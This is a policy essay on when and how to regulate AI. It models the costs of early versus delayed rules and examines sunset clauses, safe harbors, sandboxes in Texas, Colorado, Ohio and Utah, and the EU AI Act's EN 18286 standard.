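A legislature that knows the risk will require low care if the risk is mild and high care if it is severe. The cost is then 3 or 9, so the expected cost of an informed decision is 6. The legislature has five main options over the two periods.

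| What the legislature does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires low care in both periods | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Has no rule, then writes the right one | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Requires low care, then writes the right rule | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Requires high care in both periods | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Requires high care, then writes the right rule | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Waiting does badly here because, compared with requiring high care, having no rule adds 10 to the cost of the first period, while learning the truth cuts the cost of the second period only from 7 to 6.

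Suppose the legislature tries to revise its first rule but fails with probability q. If a low-care rule survives when the risk is severe, the cost to society is 21 instead of 9. If a high-care rule survives when the risk is mild, the cost is 5 instead of 3. Severe and mild risk are equally likely, so a failed revision adds 6 on average after a low-care rule and 1 after a high-care rule. The expected total cost is therefore 18 + 6q when the legislature starts with low care and 13 + q when it starts with high care.

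A lax rule therefore makes failed revision six times as costly. It still costs less than waiting, which costs 23, as long as q is below 5/6. That threshold is high, but it falls if the bad rule lasts longer. If the second period is five times as long as the first, the lax rule costs 42 + 30q and waiting costs 47, so the lax rule is better only when q is below 1/6.

The chance that revision fails also probably differs between the two rules. If the risk turns out to be severe, a firm under the lax rule saves 4 a period if the rule stays, so it will probably lobby to keep it. If the risk turns out to be mild, a firm under the strict rule saves 4 a period if the rule is revised, so it will probably lobby for the revision that society wants. The lax rule is therefore more likely to remain in place after it should have been revised, and it does more damage than the strict rule when that happens.

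A strict first rule is not always the cheaper choice. If no revisions fail, starting with high care is cheaper only when the chance that the risk is severe exceeds one in seven. At one in ten, starting with low care costs 8.4 and starting with high care costs 9. High care may also require a one-off investment that firms cannot recover. In the original example, starting with low care is cheaper once that investment exceeds 10. People who disagree about early AI rules often disagree about how likely the risk is to be severe and how large this investment would be, and no theory of lawmaking can settle either question.

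### How well the example fits AI

The example assumes that regulators learn the true risk in time and that the risk then stays the same. AI developers keep releasing new models, so evidence that one model is safe may not apply to the next. Regulators may also learn little while they wait if developers do not have to share test results.

It also assumes that severe harm causes a loss of 30 and that the second period then begins as usual. A catastrophe could do damage that no later law could repair, which makes care in the first period more valuable. Rinehart holds that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection helps only if it comes while someone can still prevent the harm, and a legislature that has decided to wait may not have given anyone that job.

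Assuming that firms take no care without a new rule biases the comparison against waiting more than any other assumption does. Firms already face lawsuits and consumer protection law, and Rinehart counts more than 500 AI-related federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. If existing law leads firms to take low care, waiting costs 18, the same as a low-care rule that the legislature is certain to revise, and there is no weak rule to get rid of afterwards. This is the strongest argument for waiting, but it is weaker where victims rarely sue, and it fails if the legislature removes liability or blocks state law while it waits.

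Testing may become cheaper as tools improve, which favours writing the rule later. But a product can harm more people as more people use it, which favours writing the rule earlier.

### Why old rules survive

American limits on chemicals in workplace air show how long a precise rule can last. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted most of its limits soon after Congress created the legal framework in 1970. Many came from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists, by way of earlier federal rules. The association has kept updating its list, but by 2015, 95 percent of the legal limits had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), a trade press report. OSHA calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate" and advises employers to consider stricter ones, but the old limits are still the law.

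ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* reports a survey in which 85 percent of respondents used the legal limits and 24 percent used their own company's limits, which were almost always stricter. An outdated limit may still protect workers better than none, just as low care is better than no care in the example. But most people keep using the legal limit even after the agency that enforces it has said it is outdated.

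Changing such a rule is slow. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict court review. Other agencies may move faster, but seven years is far too long for a rule about AI models that developers replace every few months.

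A rule is harder to revise once firms have spent money complying with it. A developer that has built a record-keeping system around one list of documents, for example, would have to pay again if the list changed. Firms may even spend early on purpose. *The attenuation of legal change* (Franzoni, 2024) describes a "fait accompli strategy", in which firms do this so that a change in the law would cost more and lawmakers will favor them.

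Businesses also come to depend on an old rule. Auditors sell checks against its requirements, and consultants sell help with passing them. Established firms that have paid for compliance may defend even a strict rule if new competitors would have to pay too. Some strict rules may therefore last longer than they should, although firms usually oppose strict rules to save money.

Legislatures also cause delays because they have limited time and a law already on the books seldom looks as urgent as a new problem. Fon and Parisi point out that amending a detailed code takes more work because each change has to fit with the provisions around it. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) adds that special interests defend existing laws and legislators defend their own reputations. The article uses this to argue for a moratorium on AI regulation and a federal approach instead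 of separate state laws. But Congress would have to pass a law to impose a moratorium, and that law would attract defenders too.

Courts can make an old rule last longer by treating compliance as proof of adequate care. A firm that meets the rule then has no legal reason to do more, however much it has learned since. Lawsuits also stop revealing new evidence of the rule's weaknesses. An outdated rule does less damage where courts can still find a compliant firm negligent, as in American vehicle law, because the rule is only a minimum and the duty to take reasonable care can come to require more.

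Some laws do get revised. *Obsolescence* (Schwartz and Scott, 2021) describes how organised interest groups quickly updated American statutes on subjects such as secured credit and bankruptcy, with little say from the wider public. A legislature that looks incapable of change may move fast when an organised industry asks it to, so q depends heavily on who wants the revision.

### Products become entrenched too

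Supporters of early rules reply that having no rule also leads to lock-in, because products spread while lawmakers wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

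*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads because more people and companies acquire an interest in it. For example, thousands of employers might buy an AI hiring tool and dismiss the recruiters who used to do the work. They would then resist a rule that made them switch the tool off, even if they would have accepted the same rule before buying it.

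The two-period example has so far assumed that a legislature that waits will always write the right rule afterwards. Suppose instead that it fails to write any rule with probability p. Failure raises the cost of the second period from 6 to 17, so the expected total cost of waiting is 23 + 11p. A low-care rule that nobody can revise costs 24, so even that rule is better than waiting if p is above 1/11. Anyone who argues for waiting because legislatures cannot fix bad laws has to explain why the same legislatures would pass good ones later, when the industry opposing them has grown.

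Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. Regulators eventually brought many kinds of pollution under control, including car exhaust, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes such successes partly to familiar mechanisms, since even a new engine produces exhaust whose chemistry is already known. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safer than critics expected because their risks were concentrated in a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardized machines. Competent organisations ran them, so precautions could become part of the equipment and the routine.

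AI only partly resembles these successes. A handful of companies train the most capable models, which makes training easier to supervise than the use of AI across the economy. But many of the ways AI could do harm are new, and the article finds that risks are hardest to manage when the mechanism is new or the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. According to the article, catching up late also works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

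Collingridge thought people could make the dilemma less severe by choosing technologies and policies they could correct. Genus and Stirling describe his advice to keep several options available, avoid dependence on any one technology and limit how deeply it becomes embedded. For AI, a first law might require developers to keep records, report accidents and be able to withdraw a model from use, without fixing which tests a model must pass to count as safe. These duties would help lawmakers write a better rule later and make that rule easier to enforce. However, a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

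### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This counters inertia, because supporters of the old law can no longer keep it by blocking a vote. It also gives lawmakers an occasion to use what they have learned. Fagan and Khan report that most research on the timing of laws favours temporary or phased rules for this reason.

If a rule expires and nobody agrees on a replacement, the outcome depends on what law remains. In the two-period example, a low-care rule without a sunset clause costs 18 + 6q, where q is the chance of failing to agree, because failure leaves the rule in place. With a sunset clause, failure leaves no rule at all, and the cost becomes 18 + 11q. The clause therefore helps only if it cuts the chance of failure by almost half. For a high-care rule, it would have to cut that chance by ten elevenths.

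Lawmakers could instead have a stricter rule take effect when the first one expires. A low-care rule that switches to high care unless the legislature acts costs only 18 + q. It also shifts the task of persuading lawmakers to firms that want to keep the lighter rule. They must show that the risk is mild, and they often hold the evidence.

For the same reason, sunset clauses are better suited to legal protections for firms than to safety requirements, which stop protecting the public when they expire. When a liability shield or preemption clause expires, the earlier law applies again. For example, the draft Great American AI Act has a three-year limit on preemption, after which state AI laws would apply again if the states had not repealed them.

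Expiry also gives lobbyists a deadline to work towards. A company that would lose a valuable protection can spend heavily on lobbying for renewal, while the people the company might harm are scattered and may not know about the deadline. The company can argue that it invested in reliance on the law, and its allies can attach the renewal to a budget or defence bill that Congress has to pass. Legislators may come to like short expiry periods because each renewal brings donors back. Repeated extensions can make a temporary protection permanent.

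Short terms can weaken safety as well. Pindyck notes that firms and consumers would probably delay some investments if they thought the government might reverse a policy. A developer may be unwilling to build an expensive testing facility for a rule that could lapse in two years. The term has to be long enough to justify such spending and short enough to keep a bad rule from becoming hard to repeal. To inform the renewal vote, lawmakers can require firms to report accidents and test results during the term and have a body independent of the industry publish an assessment before the law expires.

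## Safe harbors and presumptions of compliance

Safe harbors and rebuttable presumptions both give a firm legal protection for meeting a stated condition. Their effect on safety depends on what the firm must do to qualify, which claims the protection covers, who has to prove what, how a firm loses the protection, and who updates the condition.

Ohio created a safe harbor for data breaches in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business qualifies if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The protection covers tort claims (civil suits over wrongful harm) alleging that a failure to use reasonable security caused a breach, so a customer can still sue for breach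 of contract. It is an affirmative defence, so the business has to prove that it qualified.

When the publisher of a framework revises it, businesses that rely on it have one year to comply with the new version. This partly addresses lock-in, because the requirements for protection can improve without a vote in the legislature. A law that named a single dated edition would keep protecting businesses that met that edition long after attackers had learned to get around its safeguards. However, bodies outside the state's control decide what qualifies for protection, and they may revise their frameworks slowly.

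### How protection changes care

Suppose a firm with the product from the two-period example has adopted low care and then learns that the risk is severe. High care would cost it 4 more and cut expected harm by 16, from 20 to 4.

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will upgrade from low care, because spending 4 saves it 16 in liability. If low care already satisfies a conclusive safe harbor, which no evidence can defeat, the upgrade saves the firm nothing, so it does not upgrade. If low care instead earns a rebuttable presumption that fails with probability r, the firm expects to save 16r by upgrading. It upgrades only if 16r exceeds 4, which means r must exceed 1/4.

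This treats r as fixed. If the upgrade guaranteed that the presumption would hold, the firm would save 20r instead and would upgrade once r exceeded 1/5. Either way, a presumption keeps firms careful only if injured people or regulators have a realistic chance of rebutting it. They need evidence to do that, and the firm usually holds most of it. A presumption therefore works better if firms must also disclose test results and accidents.

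The reason a protection fails also matters. Suppose an affirmative defence fails 40 percent of the time because the firm keeps poor records, and spending 1 on better records would cut this to 10 percent. Low care with good records costs the firm 4: 1 for care, 1 for records and 2 in expected damages. High care costs it 6.6 with poor records and 6.4 with good ones. The firm therefore buys the records and does not upgrade its product, although it would have upgraded the product if better records had not been an option. Deng and colleagues' "symbolic compliance" can arise this way without bad faith.

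### When a safe harbor makes firms more careful

The case for safe harbors is that they encourage precautions by firms that would otherwise take none. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Ohio Chamber Supports Business Cybersecurity Safe Harbor* argued that the state's law would encourage businesses to invest in security and give them guidance on what is reasonable, while leaving judges and juries to decide whether a business had earned the defence. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* replied that the law would encourage a race to the bottom and let companies avoid compensating victims.

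Both can be right about different firms. Many victims never sue, so a firm may expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes. The table shows what a firm does with and without a conclusive safe harbor for low care, using the severe-risk figures from the two-period example, where taking no care leads to harm of 30.

| Share of the harm that the firm expects to pay for | Care without the safe harbor | Care with the safe harbor |
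|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3 percent | None | None |
| 3.3 to 10 percent | None | Low |
| 10 to 25 percent | Low | Low |
| Above 25 percent | High | Low |

The safe harbor makes firms more careful when they face little threat of a lawsuit, but less careful when the threat is serious. Requiring high care to qualify would never make a firm less careful. But it would attract few firms, because only those expecting to pay for 20 to 25 percent of the harm would raise their care to qualify. Lawmakers therefore need to know roughly how often victims sue now. AI hiring tools are probably near the top of the table, and products that cause visible physical injuries nearer the bottom.

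### How demanding the condition has to be

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer service chatbot. A firm loses money when its chatbot causes an accident, such as giving unqualified legal advice. Both the supplier and the firms can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before.

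In a simplified form, each firm wants the total safety investment K that minimizes

S/K^β + λK

where S measures how much accidents cost the firm, β how quickly extra data make them rarer, and λ the price of a unit of data. The best level for the firm is (βS/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If β and λ are both 1 and S is 10,000, the firm chooses 100.

Tsoy proves that a legal minimum below the level firms already choose has no effect. If firms already invest 100, a minimum of 60 leaves investment at 100, while a minimum of 150 raises it to 150, unless the cost leads firms to stop using the language model. Laufer and colleagues had earlier found, using a model with one supplier and one firm, that weak regulation could reduce investment. Tsoy attributes that result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

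Tsoy does not analyze safe harbors, but the same formula shows that a weak safe harbor does more damage than a weak legal minimum. A firm that meets a legal minimum still pays for its accidents. Suppose instead that investing 60 qualifies the firm for a safe harbor that removes three quarters of its accident costs, leaving only the damage to its reputation. The firm then minimizes 2,500/K + K, which is lowest at K = 50. Because it must invest 60 to qualify, its investment falls from 100 to 60.

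A stricter condition has the opposite effect. If the firm must invest 150 to qualify, its total cost is about 167, compared with 200 outside the safe harbor, so it raises its investment to 150. If the requirement is above about 187, the firm would rather give up the protection and keep investing 100. The condition is therefore useful only between what firms already do and the most they would do in exchange for protection. Firms know both amounts better than lawmakers do, and they have a reason to make their current efforts sound expensive.

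The model is also relevant to who should have to meet the condition. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little because the firms do not fully repay it for making their products safer, which supports setting a minimum for the supplier. But the firms invest less when the supplier invests more, so total safety in the model rises only once the supplier's contribution alone exceeds the level the firms would have chosen. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so its results apply better to faulty chatbots than to the worst harms a frontier developer could cause.

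### What Texas and Colorado required

NIST's guidance plays a fairly small part in the safe harbor in Texas's 2025 AI law. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court cannot find a firm liable if the firm discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a firm that relies on internal review must also comply substantially with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

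The defence rewards firms for looking for problems, not just for completing paperwork, but it does not require them to fix or report the violations they find. A separate provision gives a firm 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it. If the firm cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its internal policies, the state cannot sue. A firm can therefore wait for the notice and often pay nothing, which weakens its reason to search early. The threat is stronger for violations that cannot be cured, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

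Texas also presumes, unconditionally, that every defendant used reasonable care. This cannot encourage care, because a careless firm gets the same presumption. That may not matter much, since the law's prohibitions mostly concern intentional misconduct and none sets a duty of reasonable care. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law prohibits only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. After a complaint through the state's website, the attorney general may demand a firm's performance metrics, its system's known limitations and a description of its safeguards. These demands may do more for safety than the prohibitions.

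The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required much more. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer using AI to screen applicants, for example, had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact every year, check that it was not discriminating, and offer rejected applicants an appeal. If the employer did this and followed any further rules from the attorney general, it was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. The EU gives a similar presumption to firms that follow its official technical standards.

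Colorado also had an affirmative defence, similar to the Texas one but stricter. It required a firm to discover the violation, cure it, and otherwise comply with a recognised risk framework.

| Provision | What the firm must do | Claims covered | Who must prove it | Who updates the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio 2018, defence | Follow a written security program based on a recognised framework | Tort suits over data breaches | The firm | Framework publishers |
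| Texas 2025, defence | Discover its own violation by a listed method | Penalty actions by the attorney general | Not stated | The legislature; NIST and others for the framework |
| Texas 2025, presumption | Nothing | Penalty actions by the attorney general | The state must rebut it | The legislature |
| Colorado 2024, presumption | Carry out the listed assessments, checks and disclosures | Actions by the attorney general | The state must rebut it | The attorney general, by rule |
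| Colorado 2024, defence | Discover and cure the violation, and comply with a recognised framework | Actions by the attorney general | The firm | Framework publishers and the attorney general |

Of the provisions in the table, only Ohio's protects firms from claims by people they have injured. Colorado's 2024 law stated that its presumption and defence did not apply to any other legal claim. An employer that met every condition but still discriminated could lose a case under ordinary anti-discrimination law, so it had a reason to take care besides the threat of enforcement by the attorney general.

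### Why Colorado gave up its presumption

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law "with reservations" and criticised it for creating a "complex compliance regime", according to Argento and Gordon, lawyers at the employment firm Littler. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The legislature failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025 and postponed the law instead.

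Polis then appointed an 18-member task force. Its meetings were not fully open to the public, and its format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. In March 2026 the group recommended replacing audit requirements with transparency notices. Polis said the group's industry members and consumer advocates supported the recommendation unanimously (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026)).

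Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* reports that the AI developer xAI had challenged Colorado's AI law, and that on 27 April a court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. The attorney general had decided not to write detailed rules until the legislature finished its work, so firms could not tell exactly what the presumption would require, and it gave them little of the certainty it was supposed to provide. Lawmakers introduced the replacement bill on 1 May and passed it by 9 May.

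Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* welcomes the removal of "vague standards", including the duty of reasonable care. The presumption disappeared too because it had no purpose without that duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires businesses to tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, businesses must explain the AI's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. They must also keep records for three years.

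The new law states twice that complying with it is no defence to a violation of any other law. Colorado gave firms clearer requirements without immunity, but weakened prevention considerably in the process. An employer can now send every notice on time without ever testing whether its software discriminates. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), privacy advocates at EPIC describe the change as a repeal of significant portions of the original act. Some testing will probably continue because firms still face discrimination suits. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using risk frameworks to show that they took reasonable care.

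Colorado's new law also gives firms 60 days to cure most violations, but with tighter limits than in Texas. The attorney general can skip the cure period for firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. The cure provision expires in 2030. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms failed to cure violations in time, which will give legislators some evidence before they decide whether to renew the provision.

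### What Ohio's experience shows

Ohio's safe harbor is old enough for researchers to evaluate, but no published study appears to have examined whether it improved security or reduced breaches. The available sources are mostly legal commentary, which suggests that the protection is weaker than the name implies. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that many of the listed frameworks have no standard certification process, so a business may struggle to prove that it conforms. Cooley's *Ohio Enacts Liability Safe Harbor for Entities That Maintain Specified Cybersecurity Programs* adds that the defence does not end a lawsuit early, because the business has to prove the facts. The Akron Legal News says that the law is "not really a safe harbor", since the statute does not specify what effect the defence has at trial.

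These doubts disappoint firms but may be good for safety, because a business that is unsure whether its defence will succeed still has a reason to prevent breaches. But the doubts could also discourage businesses from adopting a framework, and without data nobody can say which effect is larger.

Other states have copied the idea anyway. By October 2025, six states had some form of data security safe harbor, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). Some of these laws are less demanding. Utah lets businesses follow their own reasonable framework and requires them only to "reasonably" comply with it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) place these laws among several state attempts to define reasonable security, some of which require it instead of rewarding it.

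*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) compared states over time and found that laws requiring firms to disclose breaches had no effect on how many occurred. This is only weak evidence about safe harbors, which work through a different incentive, but it shows that a sensible-looking policy can fail. States adopted their safe harbors in different years, so researchers could test them the same way.

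### Private verifiers

Lawmakers can also let a private organisation decide whether a firm qualifies for protection. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certified system would have had an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body whose methods had become obsolete.

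Certification by a verifier could demand much more than paperwork, since the verifier can test a system and keep checking it after release. The verifier can also change its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which suits frontier models. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers. If one verifier accepts low care and another requires high care, and both certificates give the same protection, the developer saves 4 by choosing the lenient one. Verifiers that want customers will therefore tend to lower their requirements.

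Making verifiers pay a share s of the harm from systems they certify would counter this. The lenient verifier would expect to pay 20s and the strict one 4s, so the lenient one would have to charge 16s more. Once s exceeds 1/4, the extra fee exceeds the developer's saving of 4. Lawmakers could instead assign verifiers to developers, or have a public body recheck a sample of certified systems. California's September 2026 laws on who may verify AI systems and on registering auditors address part of the problem, but an independent and qualified verifier can still apply a weak test. Whatever the test, a certificate that gives complete protection removes the developer's reason to act on dangers it discovers later, unless it must report them and the verifier can suspend the certificate.

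### Sandboxes as temporary safe harbors

In a regulatory sandbox, the state agrees not to enforce certain rules while a firm tests a product under supervision. The Texas law created one in which a firm can test its system for up to 36 months. To enter, the firm must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it would limit any harm. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the firm for violating a waived rule. They cannot waive the AI law's own prohibitions, and the sandbox provisions do not bar lawsuits by injured users.

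In return, participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, and the department running the program must send the legislature an annual report recommending changes to the law. A sandbox is one of the better ways to learn before writing a permanent rule, because a small trial can reveal much of what lawmakers need to know while exposing only a fraction of the product's eventual users. The results may look too favourable, though, because careful firms are more likely to apply and a small trial can easily miss rare accidents.

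Utah has run a similar scheme since 2024. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements of up to twelve months, with a possible extension, that reduce a firm's fines or give it time to cure violations. The terms depend on the product, so the office can ask for different safeguards on a mental health chatbot than on a tool for scheduling appointments. The scheme works only if the office has the expertise to know which safeguards to ask for.

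The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow much longer exemptions. Companies could obtain two-year waivers from federal regulations and renew them for up to ten years in total. Two years may be enough to find out whether a rule is unnecessary, but a product exempted for ten years could become as entrenched as if the rule had never existed.

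## Technical standards as checklists: the EU AI Act

Colorado's attorney general put off writing the rules on how firms could earn the state's presumption of reasonable care. The EU AI Act gives the comparable task to private standards bodies. A company that follows one of their approved technical standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must treat its AI system as meeting the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

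The EU has regulated products such as toys and machinery this way since 1985. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the AI Act is the first law to use the method for fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination. Engineers can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but they have no agreed way to determine how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable.

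### From a general duty to a published standard

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for keeping their products within the law. Providers are the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market under their own names. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The article lists the subjects the policies and procedures must cover, such as testing, data management and incident reporting, but sets few criteria for judging whether they are adequate.

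EN 18286 supplies the detail. The Commission first requested standards more than three years before the citation that gave EN 18286 legal effect.

| Step | Who acts | Dates for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request a standard | European Commission | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Pass the general duty | European Parliament and Council | In force since August 2024 |
| Draft the standard | JTC 21, a committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Draft for public comment in October 2025 |
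| Adopt the standard | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Review it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |
| Apply the duty to firms | Regulators | From 2 December 2027 |

The citation matters most to firms. A company that bought the standard in the summer of 2026 and followed every clause had no presumption until October, when the Commission cited it through an implementing decision recorded by Digital Policy Alert. According to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption extends only to requirements that the cited standard, or the relevant part of it, covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and EN 18286 covers one of them.

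European Commission officials attend the meetings where the standards are written, but do not write them. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard is inadequate, the Commission can withdraw the citation.

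### What EN 18286 checks

The standard is mostly about how a company organises itself. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a provider to work out which legal requirements apply to it, write a strategy for meeting them, and document the result. Other clauses cover staff competence, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A clause on verification and validation requires the provider to check the product as well as its own procedures. But because the standard applies to every sector, from medical software to hiring tools, it cannot set an acceptable error rate for any of them.

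The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. The draft's definition makes the standard somewhat circular, because Article 17 requires a management system that ensures compliance with the Act, and EN 18286 describes one whose aim is compliance with the Act. To determine how accurate its AI system must be, a provider still has to use another cited standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a company that makes fall detectors relies on a method it developed in-house after assessing the risks.

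Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of qualified women. A company following EN 18286 should have a procedure that could find this difference, a record of it and a person responsible for dealing with it. The standard has no rule for deciding whether a gap of ten percentage points is too large. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can take every prescribed step against bias and "then the harm may still be there". JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

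EN 18286 covers a company's paperwork more than its product. This is partly a strength when lawmakers know little about the risk, because a general duty to monitor a product and correct its faults goes out of date slowly. But regulators learn little about the product from it. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, yet EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources. This was hard to avoid because Article 17 regulates the company and not the product. As a result, the first standard to carry a presumption of conformity under the Act is among the least informative about whether an AI system is safe.

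For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider assesses itself. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, an independent certifier takes part. According to slides by BSI (2026), a British certifier, that assessment covers the quality management system, the technical documents, and the AI models and datasets. For certain biometric systems, a provider may assess itself if it fully applies the relevant cited standards; otherwise it must hire a certifier. Applying the standards therefore gives these providers certainty and also lets them avoid an outside check.

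### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They do not publish a list of JTC 21's participants, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal other participants' names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but Microsoft and IBM had four each, more than almost any European company.

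In its written answers of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was still in the majority. A year later, it told the ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025, and has no official figures of its own. Neither count is very reliable, because people who advertise their committee work online may be unusual, and so may people who answer a questionnaire about diversity. An "independent" expert may also have industry clients.

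Headcounts understate industry's influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can send experts through several national bodies. One participant described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Drafting also often begins with an open call for text, which favours companies that already have an internal policy to submit. A standard modelled on what large firms already do will cost them little and may not make them any more careful, like a legal minimum set below existing practice in Tsoy's model. It could still improve practice at smaller firms that do less.

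The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise, and that private companies are the main users of the result. This is a good argument for having companies' engineers on the committee, because officials who have never built a hiring model could easily require a test that is impossible to run, or one that any system would pass. But it does little to justify hiding whom the engineers work for.

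Some evidence suggests that companies do not always get their way. Hallensleben said that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. The obvious candidate for Article 17 was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that many firms could have used worldwide. The Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and its overall purpose differed from the Act's. The draft of EN 18286, the European quality management standard, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, led the working group responsible for the standard. ANEC, which represents consumers and receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for all its standards work, also took part. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC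 said the standard means stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

The ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In April 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important issues remained about public access to JTC 21's minutes and membership, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). Her final decision in November found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

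### Skipping the final vote

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote on a draft, and then a formal vote on the revised text. By October 2025 JTC 21 was far behind schedule, so CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten the process. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then received a favourable vote at the enquiry, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version of the standard.

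This saves months, but it makes commenting less useful. Suppose a national body notices during the enquiry that a required bias test misses discrimination against older applicants. The committee could still publish the standard with the weak test, and if the Commission cited the standard, companies could earn the presumption of conformity by running that test until a new edition came out. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, which should limit the damage but also means companies would be building their procedures around a text that its writers already planned to change.

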